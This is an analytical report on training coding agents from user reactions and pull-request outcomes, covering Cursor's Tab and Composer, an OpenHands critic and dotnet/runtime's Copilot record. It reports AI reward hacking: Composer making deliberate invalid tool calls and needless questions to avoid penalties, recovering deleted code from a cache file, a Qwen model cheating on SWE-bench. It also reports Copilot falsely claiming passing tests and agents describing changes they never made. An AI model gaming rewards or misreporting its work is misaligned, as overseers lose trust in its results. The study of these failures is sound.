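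Some comments will be wrong or reflect a standard that other maintainers don't share. METR's maintainers asked for changes to 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Some training methods would handle such comments better than others. Hübotter and colleagues' basic method moves the weights towards whatever the feedback implies, without checking whether it is right. Song and colleagues' second-attempt method is safer, because a wrong critique that leads to a wrong second answer earns no reward. Agrawal and colleagues' program discards new instructions that don't raise the score.

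Those safeguards need a reliable way to score new attempts, which is easy for a puzzle with a known answer but slow for a PR. Even the shortest run by Agrawal and colleagues scored 1,839 attempts, which would take a maintainer about 920 hours at 30 minutes each. Most of the attempts were used only to choose between sets of instructions. The program learned from as few as 79, but reviewing those would still take about 40 hours. A team could save this time by scoring attempts with tests and asking maintainers only for comments. However, it would then be choosing instructions with the kind of tests that hundreds of patches in METR's study had passed, and maintainers rejected many of those patches.

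## Models trained on what users accept and reject

Maintainers would take far too long to score thousands of attempts, but companies that sell coding tools already see millions of reactions to AI-written code every day, and some train models on them. The most detailed public accounts come from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but most of its research appeared under the old name.

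### When a suggestion is worth showing

The Cursor Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It can show a suggestion whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and pressing Tab accepts it. In 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Wrong suggestions distract people, so Tab has to decide when to show nothing. An early version of GitHub Copilot used a separate small model for this. It scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using reinforcement learning. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified set of rewards:

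| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is *p*, showing it earns an average reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the option to jump elsewhere in the code.

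The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both received the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to dismiss. With an old acceptance rate of 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. The higher rate therefore means only that Tab interrupted people less for about the same amount of useful code, not that it gave them more.

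### The same rule for pull requests

An agent could use a similar threshold to decide whether to open a PR. A PR mainly takes up the maintainer's review time, whether or not it is merged. If a review takes *R* minutes, a merged change is worth *V* minutes of a programmer's time, and the PR has probability *p* of being merged, opening it is worthwhile on average when *pV* is greater than *R*, or when *p* is above *R*/*V*. In the next table, the review times come from Microsoft's account of dotnet/runtime, and the values of the changes are invented.

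| Change | Review time | Value if merged | Chance of merging needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line bug fix | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 17% |
| Large feature | 60 minutes | 4 hours | 25% |
| Complicated but minor improvement | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 67% |
| Tidying that nobody asked for | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | Never worth opening |

Faulty merges raise the threshold. If one merged change in 20 causes a fault that takes eight hours to repair, each merge is worth 24 minutes less on average, and the minor improvement in the third row needs a 91% chance of merging instead of 67%.

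The rule also depends on whose time the reward counts. When a team reviews its own agent's PRs, the people who benefit from the PRs also spend time reviewing them. Someone who sends an unsolicited PR to a stranger's project spends almost no time on the review. An agent trained to serve only that person would have a threshold near zero and open nearly every PR it could write.

Estimating *p* is harder for PRs than for suggestions. Tab's users react almost at once, and reinforcement learning makes the model vary its behaviour, so it keeps testing suggestions it might otherwise withhold. An agent that stops opening a certain kind of PR gets no further evidence about it, which is the selective labels problem again. Each test of whether its estimate is still right could take a maintainer an hour.

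A team can instead have a model judge the patch before a person reviews it. In *Abstain and Validate* (2025), a language model reads the bug report and the original code and describes what a correct fix should do. A second call compares the agent's patch with that description and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. The team can then save review time by withholding patches with low scores. But if the first call misinterprets the bug, the second will compare the patch with an incorrect description.

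### Training Composer on its users' reactions

Composer, Cursor's own agent model, edits several files and runs commands to complete a task. Companies usually train such models in simulated coding environments, which copy a computer well but not the person using it. The models can also sometimes detect the simulation, according to the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In March 2026, Cursor described a method that learns from real users instead. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle that takes about five hours:

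1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model and records billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from its engineers' own coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

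The speed matters because this kind of training works best on the current model's own output. Suppose users complain that one version of Composer writes overlong explanations, and training fixes this in the next version. Further training on the old complaints could then make the explanations too short. For Tab, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough data for the next training step.

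Pull requests provide feedback much more slowly. If a PR waited three weeks for a decision, Cursor would have updated its model about a hundred times by then, and the reward would apply to an outdated version.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With the new training, agents' edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses, rather than better code, may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

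A second company reports larger gains from user feedback, though on different measures. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) extracted training signals from what users wrote and did while working with an agent. The team's models improved on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. The benchmarks are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

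### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Cursor describes two cases in Composer's training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. The discarded examples were therefore not a random sample of its work, since Composer's own behavior determined which ones were removed. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as bad examples.

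In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. The problem was harder to spot because a good agent does ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward did not discourage unnecessary questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, though it hasn't published the new formula.

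Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns zero and a rejected suggestion earns less than zero. This works well for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. Someone who has given an agent a task still needs the work done, so the agent's reward should also penalize doing nothing. An agent rewarded for its merge rate needs the same penalty, because it could otherwise raise the rate by refusing hard tasks or not submitting doubtful work, and none of those failures would appear among its closed PRs.

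Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks. Composer currently gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. When an agent works in the background for several hours, they predict, users will respond less often but more clearly, because they will be judging a finished result. A PR decision is feedback of this kind, but it may not be clearer, because many PRs are closed for reasons unrelated to the result.

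### Cursor's later models

Cursor's later publications say much less about live feedback. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code and extra rewards for coding style and communication. The model loses points for habits that annoy users, such as leaving items unfinished on a to-do list it created. Cursor added some of these rewards during training, after the model began putting long passages of reasoning in code comments. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, but much else changed between the two models, so the scores can't show which kind of training works better.

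Composer 2.5, from May 2026, also learned from written feedback. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to call a tool that doesn't exist. One error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, so the training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and applies much the same method as Hübotter and colleagues to that single step. The hints come from Cursor's training system, not from its users.

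Simulated tasks led to reward hacking as well. Some required Composer 2.5 to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out from it what the deleted function had looked like.

Cursor's new owner, SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies trained the model together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. It doesn't say whether the training treated accepted and rejected work differently. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, about a later model, describes longer reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. It doesn't mention live feedback, though Cursor may still use it.

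### A critic trained on merges and surviving code

Wang and colleagues ran the fullest public test of PR outcomes as training data when they built a critic for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Their data contain 151,837 segments of work from 38,241 conversations. Only 9,750 segments (6%) have a merge label, and 5,349 (4%) have a code survival label.

For code survival, they counted lines across all of a segment's commits and compared them with the final merged change:

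survival = lines still present ÷ lines added or modified

Suppose a segment produced two commits. The first had 30 lines, of which 24 remain, and the second had 20, of which 6 remain. The segment's survival is (24 + 6) ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%. Another segment in the same PR produced 40 lines that the user later replaced, so its survival is zero. Both segments would count as complete successes under the merge label.

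Survival is an imperfect measure of code quality too. The software matches lines by their text and file, so a good line counts as lost if a reviewer renames a variable in it or moves it to another file. The measure also counts bad code as surviving in full if nobody reads it.

To make up for the missing labels, OpenAI's o3 model checked every segment for the 24 features mentioned earlier. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as whether it contains a correction or a request to undo the work. The other two record infrastructure problems. The critic, a small model with 4 billion weights, learned to predict these features along with the outcome. It scores a segment in about one second, compared with 17 for o3.

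Wang and colleagues tested several versions of the critic in two ways. The first measure, AUC, is the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.50. In the second test, the critic picked the attempt it rated best out of eight at a programming task, and unit tests checked whether that attempt was correct.

| What the critic learned from | AUC on users' work | Correct choice from eight attempts |
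|---|---|---|
| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival (all lines kept) and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival (at least half kept) and features | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival (exact share kept) and features | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 for merges, 0.45 for survival | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the scores of 0.58 and 0.69 that survival is a better training signal than merging. But each critic was tested on predicting its own label, so the 0.69 may mean only that survival is easier to predict. Without the features, the scores are 0.64 and 0.65, a gap that chance could easily produce. The 0.69 also comes from the best of three ways of using survival with the features, and the other two did worse than the critic trained only on merges.

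The second test is fairer because every critic had the same task. The critic trained only on merges chose no better than chance. The one trained only on survival did somewhat better, and adding the 24 features brought most versions to between 72% and 74%. So the features appear to account for most of the improvement. It is unclear how much the merge labels added to them, because the comparison has no critic trained on the features alone.

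These percentages cover only the 148 tasks, out of 500, where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Over all 500, the best critic raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%. Success here means that the code passes unit tests, which METR's maintainers showed is quite different from whether a project would merge it.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to score attempts one at a time, accepting the first that scored above 0.5. This method needed 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight and still beat a random choice by 17.7 percentage points. An agent could use such a score to decide whether to open a PR, though the threshold would have to depend on how much work a review takes.

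Critics trained on test results are easier to build, because tests can label every attempt. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a later example, was trained mostly on unit-test results. In the OpenHands data, however, the critic trained only on benchmark tasks did slightly worse than guessing at predicting what happened to users' code. It was a small model with only 4,238 training examples, so a larger one might do better.

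In a final experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a coding model directly on selected segments. They compared three sets of 3,673 segments each:

| Training data | Tasks solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Random segments | 231 (46.2%) |
| Segments the critic rated highest | 239 (47.8%) |
| Segments whose code survived in full | 252 (50.4%) |

Surviving code helped most, and random segments didn't help. But the best result is only 19 tasks above the original model, and chance alone can shift the difference between two such scores by several points. The critic's own selection added just six tasks.

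### Learning only from merged pull requests

Training on code that survived uses only the successes and discards the rest. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, did this on a far larger scale with a method called Clean-PR. They collected 16.4 million PRs from GitHub and removed those that came from bots, changed no core source code or were never merged. They classed the unmerged PRs, 24.5% of the total, as noise. About 2 million PRs remained in the final training set.

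They then rewrote each PR as a set of exact replacements, in which the model has to find a passage of code and write the new version. If the PR referred to an issue, they included its text so the model could learn to connect a problem with its solution. After training on these PRs and a second round of training on bug fixes, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 30.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same model with only the second round solved 17.6%.

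The result shows that merged PRs are useful training data even though their labels are imperfect. Zhu and colleagues never trained a model with unmerged PRs, so the result doesn't show how useful those are. Another version, trained on a similar amount of PR data prepared in a more common way, solved 20.4%, so much of the improvement seems to come from how the researchers selected and formatted the changes.

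A model trained only on merged PRs has no examples of changes that reviewers refused, such as a sound fix that duplicated other work or a feature that the maintainers didn't want. Zhu and colleagues found that training on mistakes can help. They showed a model files that an earlier model had wrongly chosen to edit and trained it to answer that these needed no changes, which raised the score from 27.4% to 30.6%. The researchers could identify these mistakes by checking against the correct fix, but a PR closed without merging usually has no correct fix to compare it with.

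### Whether rewarding approval teaches agents to please reviewers

A merge shows that a reviewer approved a change, so an agent trained on merges could learn to win approval instead of writing better code. It might describe its work too favourably, hide a doubtful decision in a long change, or report that tests passed when they hadn't. In the case from Cynthia and colleagues in which Copilot falsely reported that all tests were passing, the developer later accepted the PR. A reward based on that merge would have reinforced the false report along with the useful edits.

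Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for misleading descriptions in 23,247 PRs from AIDev. Their program compared each description with the code, for example by checking whether a PR that mentioned tests had changed any test files. It flagged 406 PRs (1.7%). In a check against 600 PRs that people had labelled, about a quarter of the PRs it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 45% of the real mismatches. The researchers also read 432 PRs with partial or complete mismatches and found that 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made.

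Reviewers merged 28.3% of the flagged PRs, compared with 80.0% of the others. This suggests that a merge reward would discourage misleading descriptions, at least the obvious ones. But 234 of the 406 flagged PRs came from Copilot, and reviewers merged 8 of those. Copilot opens a draft with a description before it writes the code, so many of these PRs were probably abandoned drafts rather than attempts to mislead anyone. For the other four agents, reviewers merged 62% of the flagged PRs (107 of 172), compared with about 82% of the rest. The penalty for a bad description was much smaller for these agents, and most of their flagged PRs would have earned the full reward.

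The study doesn't measure the descriptions that matter most for this worry, those convincing enough to get past both the reviewer and the program. It also can't show that training on approval causes agents to mislead people, because the companies haven't disclosed whether they trained these agents on merges.

The OpenHands data are another reason for caution. Skipping reasonable tests was associated with a success rate 21 percentage points lower on SWE-bench, but the difference was only 1 point in users' own projects. In those projects, segments in which the agent added unrequested features were 4 points more likely to succeed, and segments in which it took risky steps without permission were 5 points more likely. The reason may be that these habits are more common in larger tasks that users care about finishing, but a reward based on such outcomes would still do little to discourage them.

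Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people with work to do will notice that it hasn't helped them. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" for improving the training, on the condition that the reward captures what users want.

Cursor's examples support only part of this argument. The company found and fixed both problems, but it caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, not because users complained. Users' reactions were already part of the training and hadn't prevented the behaviour. People can also react only to what they notice. A user will quickly see that an agent keeps asking questions, but may not see a security hole that causes trouble six months later.

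The Qwen Team is less optimistic than Cursor. It regards users as the most faithful judges of an agent's work, but argues that any fixed reward will eventually fail as models get better at exploiting it, so companies have to keep revising the reward. Models can exploit automatic tests too. On three versions of SWE-bench, the team's model solved 28.57% of the tasks by cheating, such as by looking up the original fix. After the team removed poor tasks from the training data and began monitoring the model's behaviour, the share solved by cheating fell to 0.56%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

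A model is less able to earn rewards by pleasing a reviewer when those rewards depend on what happens to the code later. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the codebase is one example. For PRs, a company could wait a few months and subtract points for changes that somebody had to revert or repair. Barnett's finding that merged agent PRs more often need follow-up fixes suggests that this would make a difference. However, the longer delay conflicts with the need for fresh data.

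### What companies have not published

No major AI laboratory appears to have published how, or whether, it trains models on merged and closed PRs. Cursor has disclosed more than most, but its accounts of Composer mention edits and follow-up messages, not PR outcomes. The Qwen Team does use merged PRs, but turns them into practice tasks. It restores the code to its earlier state, asks the model to solve the original issue, and uses the PR's tests to check its answer. The team uses the maintainer's decision to select tasks, not to score the model's work.

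Other researchers try to train models to write code that maintainers would accept, but don't use maintainers' decisions as feedback. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), an AI grader compares several solutions that pass the same tests and gives more credit to the better ones, such as a focused fix that follows the project's conventions. The trained agents needed fewer steps and tokens. Whether maintainers would merge more of their code remains untested.

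If a laboratory trains on PR outcomes, outsiders would need to know how it labels closed PRs, especially those closed without explanation. Wang and colleagues published their labelling method and released their critic, but they used the critic to choose between attempts and select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. Therefore, no public experiment has yet had a coding agent learn directly from maintainers' decisions to merge or close its PRs.

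## One large project's record: dotnet/runtime

Few teams can retrain the model behind their coding agent, but any team can change what the agent reads before it starts and which tasks it gets. The fullest public record of a team doing this comes from dotnet/runtime. Stephen Toub, writing for Microsoft, counted every PR opened there between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it is reporting on its own product, but the PRs are public and anyone can recount them.

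| Who wrote the PR | Merged | Closed | Open | Merge rate (decided PRs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Community | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Copilot | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |
| Other bots | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% |

Toub warns against reading the 19-point gap between Copilot and Microsoft staff as a difference in skill. Maintainers requested all 878 Copilot PRs and mostly chose small, well-defined tasks, keeping the work that needed judgement for themselves. This raises Copilot's rate. They also used Copilot to try out ideas that a programmer would have tested privately and dropped without opening a PR, which lowers the rate. Their choice of tasks also changed over the ten months as they learned what Copilot could do.

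### A first month without build instructions

The team started using Copilot on the day GitHub announced it, with no instruction file. Copilot works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose firewall blocks most outside addresses by default. Building dotnet/runtime requires packages from some of the blocked addresses, so Copilot couldn't compile its changes or run the tests. It also had no guide to the project's complicated build commands. In PR 115762, about reading the Unicode version on iOS, Copilot struggled with the build while the pull request drew more than 100 comments, many from hostile onlookers.

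The team then opened the firewall to the package feeds, wrote a file explaining how to build the code, and added setup steps to prevent timeouts. People merged 38.1% of the decided Copilot PRs before the first of these changes and 69% afterwards.

The project had only 24 Copilot PRs in all of May, so the 38.1% must be 8 merges out of 21. The underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% to 59%. Even the top of that range is below 69%, and an agent would be expected to do better once it could run its own code. The 13 early closures are therefore weak evidence about the model, and training on them would have penalised it for a firewall setting.

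### From review comments to instructions

Later changes to the instructions addressed faults that reviewers kept finding. One change added a note about the `InternalsVisibleTo` declaration, which exposes private code. When a reviewer pointed out the declaration in one file, Copilot might remove it there but leave it in other files it had changed. A line in the instruction file applied to every later task.

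Copilot took other comments just as literally. In PR 120640, Toub asked it to bring test coverage (the share of code that the tests run) as close to 100% as possible. Copilot stopped at 71.8%. Four more requests, including one to keep going until it reached 90%, raised coverage to 75.1%.

Another recurring fault was that Copilot's tests checked the exact wording of error messages. .NET may translate those messages, so a test that passes on an English system can fail on a Japanese one. The team wrote down a rule against this, along with guidance on limiting a test to the operating systems where it applies. Microsoft reports that reviewers then had to delete or rewrite fewer tests, but gives no figure.

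Copilot would write that a change doubled the speed of some code without having measured it, so the team told it to supply benchmark results. That instruction wasn't enough, so the team also wrote a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of job, for calling EgorBot, an existing bot that runs benchmarks on dedicated machines. EgorBot posts the results and triggers Copilot to analyse them. In PR 125280, this process confirmed that a regular expression fix was faster on both Linux and macOS without anybody running a benchmark by hand.

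One unwanted edit can prompt a new instruction file. In Orleans, another Microsoft project, a developer noticed Copilot changing `global.json`, which sets the version of the .NET tools. DeagleGross (2025) then wrote an instruction file, mostly copied from a sister project, and a colleague merged it the same day.

The .NET projects have also drawn rules from their old reviews in bulk. The code-review skill of dotnet/runtime contains rules drawn from more than 43,000 maintainer comments on over 6,600 PRs. An AI reviewer using the skill is supposed to study the code before reading the PR's description, because the author's account could make it less likely to find real problems. If the reviewer is unsure, it must ask for human review instead of approving. For the build tool msbuild, dotnet (2026) condensed 10,081 comments written since 2016 into 99 rules.

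Instruction files also have a drawback, because the agent reads them with every task they apply to. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026), by the product manager Wendy Breiding, warns that teams add a rule after each mistake and rarely remove one, so the agent keeps working around problems that somebody has already fixed. One such rule in dotnet/runtime at first required Copilot to build the whole project before every task, which took about 20 minutes but prevented timeouts later. By January 2026 the timeouts had stopped, and the team dropped the requirement.

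Breiding recommends reviewing every rule and keeping only what a capable model can't work out from the code, such as which of two reasonable designs the team has chosen. The advice is plausible, but she offers no measurements to support it. The instructions in dotnet/runtime were still growing in July 2026, when a maintainer proposed a new set for the cryptography library (dotnet/runtime, *Pull requests*). Some rules are for the AI reviewer, which comments on every PR in the project. In *Add cdac CCR instructions*, rcj1 (2026) proposed a file of such rules, hoping it would "silence some of the spam comments".

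### What raised the merge rate

Microsoft concludes that preparation mattered more than the model. But the 69% figure covers ten months in which the instructions, models and tasks all changed. The monthly merge rates show the early improvement separately from the later one.

| Period | Merged | Decided | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first setup changes | 8 | 21 | 38% |
| Rest of May to October 2025 | 108 | 175 | 62% |
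| November 2025 to March 2026 | 419 | 592 | 71% |

The merge rate rose by about 24 points after the setup changes and by another 9 points later. The setup changes probably account for much of the first rise, though its size is uncertain because the 38% is uncertain. The second rise is harder to attribute. The team had added instructions in June, September and October, but the merge rate fell from about 69% in June and July to around 60% from August to October.

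Better models probably contributed to the second rise. In October, Copilot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 or 4.5. It later let users choose the model, and Toub reports that newer models noticeably improved its work and that some tasks it had failed in May now succeeded.

Task choice could also matter, since merge rates ranged from 84.7% for removing old code to 54.5% for performance work. But only 5% of the tasks were performance work, so replacing all of them with removal work would raise the overall rate by about 1.5 points, which is too little to explain 9 points. Choosing better tasks of the same kind might explain more. For example, a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault gives Copilot much more information than a report that a feature "doesn't work". Microsoft doesn't break down the kinds of task by month, so the record doesn't show how much the choices changed.

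Practice with the tool seems to have mattered less. The ten people who used Copilot most had a merge rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other 60. The heaviest users may have tried harder tasks, which would hide some of the benefit of experience.

To separate these causes, someone could give the May 2025 tasks to the old model with the current instructions and to a newer model with no instructions, then ask maintainers to judge the results without knowing which setup produced each one. Without such a test, the record supports Microsoft's claim about the first few weeks better than its claim about the whole ten months.

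### Closed pull requests that were useful

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the 253 closures for Microsoft.

| Reason | Closed PRs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired or abandoned draft | 112 | 44% |
| Wrong approach | 41 | 16% |
| Replaced by another PR | 32 | 13% |
| Design rejected | 20 | 8% |
| Useful exploration | 20 | 8% |
| Too complex for Copilot | 10 | 4% |
| CI or infrastructure problem | 7 | 3% |
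| Issue already fixed | 6 | 2% |
| Duplicate | 5 | 2% |

Microsoft blames the 112 expired drafts on the team's backlog management, saying Copilot delivered work that nobody reviewed. This is unlikely to be true of all 112, since 56 of the 253 closed PRs contained no code. Without those 56, Copilot's merge rate would be 73.1%. Nobody knows whether the code in the other expired drafts was good.

Some of the closed PRs settled a question. In PR 120638, Copilot's edits to the tests showed Toub that .NET accepted patterns such as `^*` on purpose. In PR 122749, Copilot wrote hundreds of lines to try out a faster way of searching text. Performance tests showed that the addition wasn't worth having, and the team closed both the PR and the issue. Copilot's work on PRs 120871 and 121035 showed that earlier changes had fixed the reported problems.

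This knowledge can take a lot of work to gain. PR 115826 went through 55 commits and 81 review comments before the team decided it didn't want the feature. PR 120633, the attempt to use a Windows cryptography library for an internal hashing function, ended without a merge after more than 20 commits. Copilot couldn't test the change on Windows at the time, so every round took longer. The lesson was to keep such architectural work away from Copilot, which helps with choosing tasks but not with writing the code.

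Microsoft counts 46 closures as valuable: explorations, rejected designs and issues that turned out to be fixed already. Adding them to the merges gives what it calls a "value delivery" rate of 73.7%. This measure is generous because almost any failed attempt can look instructive afterwards. A stricter count would include only PRs whose closure changed something in the record, such as those where the team also closed the issue. Outsiders could check that without relying on a language model to judge value.

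### When reviewers add their own commits

People pushed commits to 396 of the 878 Copilot PRs. Among decided PRs, they merged 86.2% of those with human commits and 55.1% of those without. This 31-point gap can't be treated as the effect of a human commit, because reviewers choose which PRs to repair. A reviewer who has already decided to merge a PR may fix a last detail by hand because that is quicker than explaining it, while one who has given up on a PR has no reason to touch it.

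The abandoned work alone could account for much of the gap. A PR with no changed lines is very unlikely to have human commits, so the 56 empty ones almost certainly belong to the group without them. Leaving them out raises that group's rate to 62.7%. If none of the 112 expired drafts had human commits, leaving out those drafts instead would raise it to about 73%. The remaining difference could still be larger or smaller than the actual effect, because reviewers also step in where Copilot's code is weakest. To measure the effect, a team would have to take PRs that reviewers considered worth saving and choose at random which ones the reviewers could edit directly.

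An agent's merge rate in dotnet/runtime also depends partly on how willing reviewers were to finish its work. Of the merged Copilot PRs, 52% contained commits from people, while only 10% of the merged human PRs had commits from someone other than the author. In the public sample that Peralta and colleagues read, reviewers had added commits to fewer than 8% of merged agent PRs.

These repairs teach less than a written comment does. In merged PRs, Copilot made 1,332 of the commits that followed the first human comment, and people made 838. The code in those 838 shows what changed but often not why, so a team that wants a rule for next time has to work out the reason.

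### The review load

Merged Copilot PRs had a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for merged human PRs. Microsoft presents this as 43% more review comments, but the totals include replies from Copilot and messages from bots. Merged Copilot PRs averaged 16.5 comments. Microsoft categorized 5,083 human comments, or about 9.5 per PR, so software wrote more than 40% of the total. Microsoft gives no such breakdown for human PRs, so it is unclear how much more human attention a Copilot PR needs.

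Of the human comments on merged PRs, 45% suggested specific changes to the code and only 1.8% questioned the overall approach. These figures exclude PRs closed without merging, and fundamental objections are more likely than other comments to lead to closure.

Two maintainers, Toub and jkotas, wrote 36% of all human feedback on Copilot PRs. They had also requested about 28% of those PRs, so some of their review work came from their own requests. The number of people commenting each month grew from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026, which should make the project less dependent on the two maintainers.

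One person can quickly create work for others. On a flight to Redmond on 6 January 2026, Toub started nine PRs with only a phone. Toub estimated that each would take 30 to 60 minutes to review, or five to nine hours of the team's time in total. Three were still open a week later, partly because nobody had got to them. The team eventually merged seven and closed two. One of the closed PRs was an experiment with a data structure, and Copilot had warned in its description against merging it.

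### Reverts as a check on merges

One check on merged PRs is how many are later reverted, or undone. dotnet/runtime reverted 3 of 535 merged Copilot PRs (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). These figures show no sign that reviewers were letting in unusually bad code. But with only three Copilot reverts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%, which is too wide a range for a close comparison.

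Any problems in the newer PRs had also had little time to appear. Maintainers requested 59% of the Copilot PRs after the start of January, less than three months before Toub collected the data.

Many faults never lead to a revert. In PR 123223, Copilot fixed a bug in decoding Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The fix was correct for the reported case, but the developer who had reported the bug later found other versions of it and opened a second PR to fix them. The first PR still counts as merged without a revert. Microsoft also warns that Copilot sometimes writes tests that treat a bug as the correct result, so a later fix looks like a new fault. Tests made up 66% of the lines in merged Copilot PRs, and developers are unlikely to revert a test that passes. Counting follow-up fixes would be a more sensitive check than counting reverts. Barnett found that follow-up fixes were more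 common after agent PRs across many projects.

### Other ways to store review lessons

Maintaining an instruction file by hand takes time, and several companies now sell tools that collect the lessons automatically. Most of the evidence on how well these tools work comes from the companies themselves.

GitHub (2026) describes a memory system for Copilot in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Suppose Copilot reviews a PR that changes a version number in three files. It can store the fact that the numbers must match, along with a reason and the exact lines of code that support the fact. When another Copilot agent later works on the project, it sees the memory and checks those lines before relying on it. If the code no longer supports the memory, the agent is supposed to store a correction. Memories expire after 28 days, according to GitHub, but an agent that finds one useful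 can store it again with a new date.

This design deals with the stale rules Breiding describes, at least where the code shows a rule is out of date. It works less well for decisions not to build something, because there may be no line of code to cite. PR 120638 was an exception because the project's tests recorded the decision.

GitHub tested the memory by comparing PRs from Copilot with and without it. The merge rate was 90% with memory and 83% without. This was an A/B test, which normally assigns users to the two versions at random, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after figures from dotnet/runtime. GitHub gives no sample sizes, but the reported p-value, below 0.00001, would require at least about 900 PRs in each group. GitHub also doesn't say whether it counted open PRs, or how many of the projects already had a good instruction file.

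Cursor's review tool, Bugbot, learns from people's reactions to its comments and from problems that only human reviewers noticed. A downvote or a critical reply counts against the kind of comment that prompted it. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the tool turns these signals into candidate rules, tries them on new PRs, and can disable any that keep getting bad reactions. More than 110,000 repositories have turned the feature on, and it has produced over 44,000 rules.

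Cursor reports that developers now resolve nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot points out before merging, up from 52% in July 2025. That improvement came from earlier changes to the tool, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules work. Cursor also used a language model to judge whether developers had resolved each comment. Bugbot could also learn to stop giving correct warnings about a rare security fault if developers keep dismissing them.

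Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes giving an AI reviewer similar past PRs from the same project instead of rules. In one case, an old PR showed the correct form of a function's declaration, which could not be determined from the current code. In another, a past reviewer's comment led the tool to point out an unused class.

Atlassian tested the idea on customers' PRs in March 2026. Developers changed their code in response to 31.9% of the tool's comments when it had no past PRs, 36.9% when it had past code changes, and 41.9% when it also had past review comments. With both, the tool wrote slightly fewer comments. For every 100 reviews, the number of comments developers acted on rose from about 73 to 88, and the number they ignored fell from about 155 to 123.

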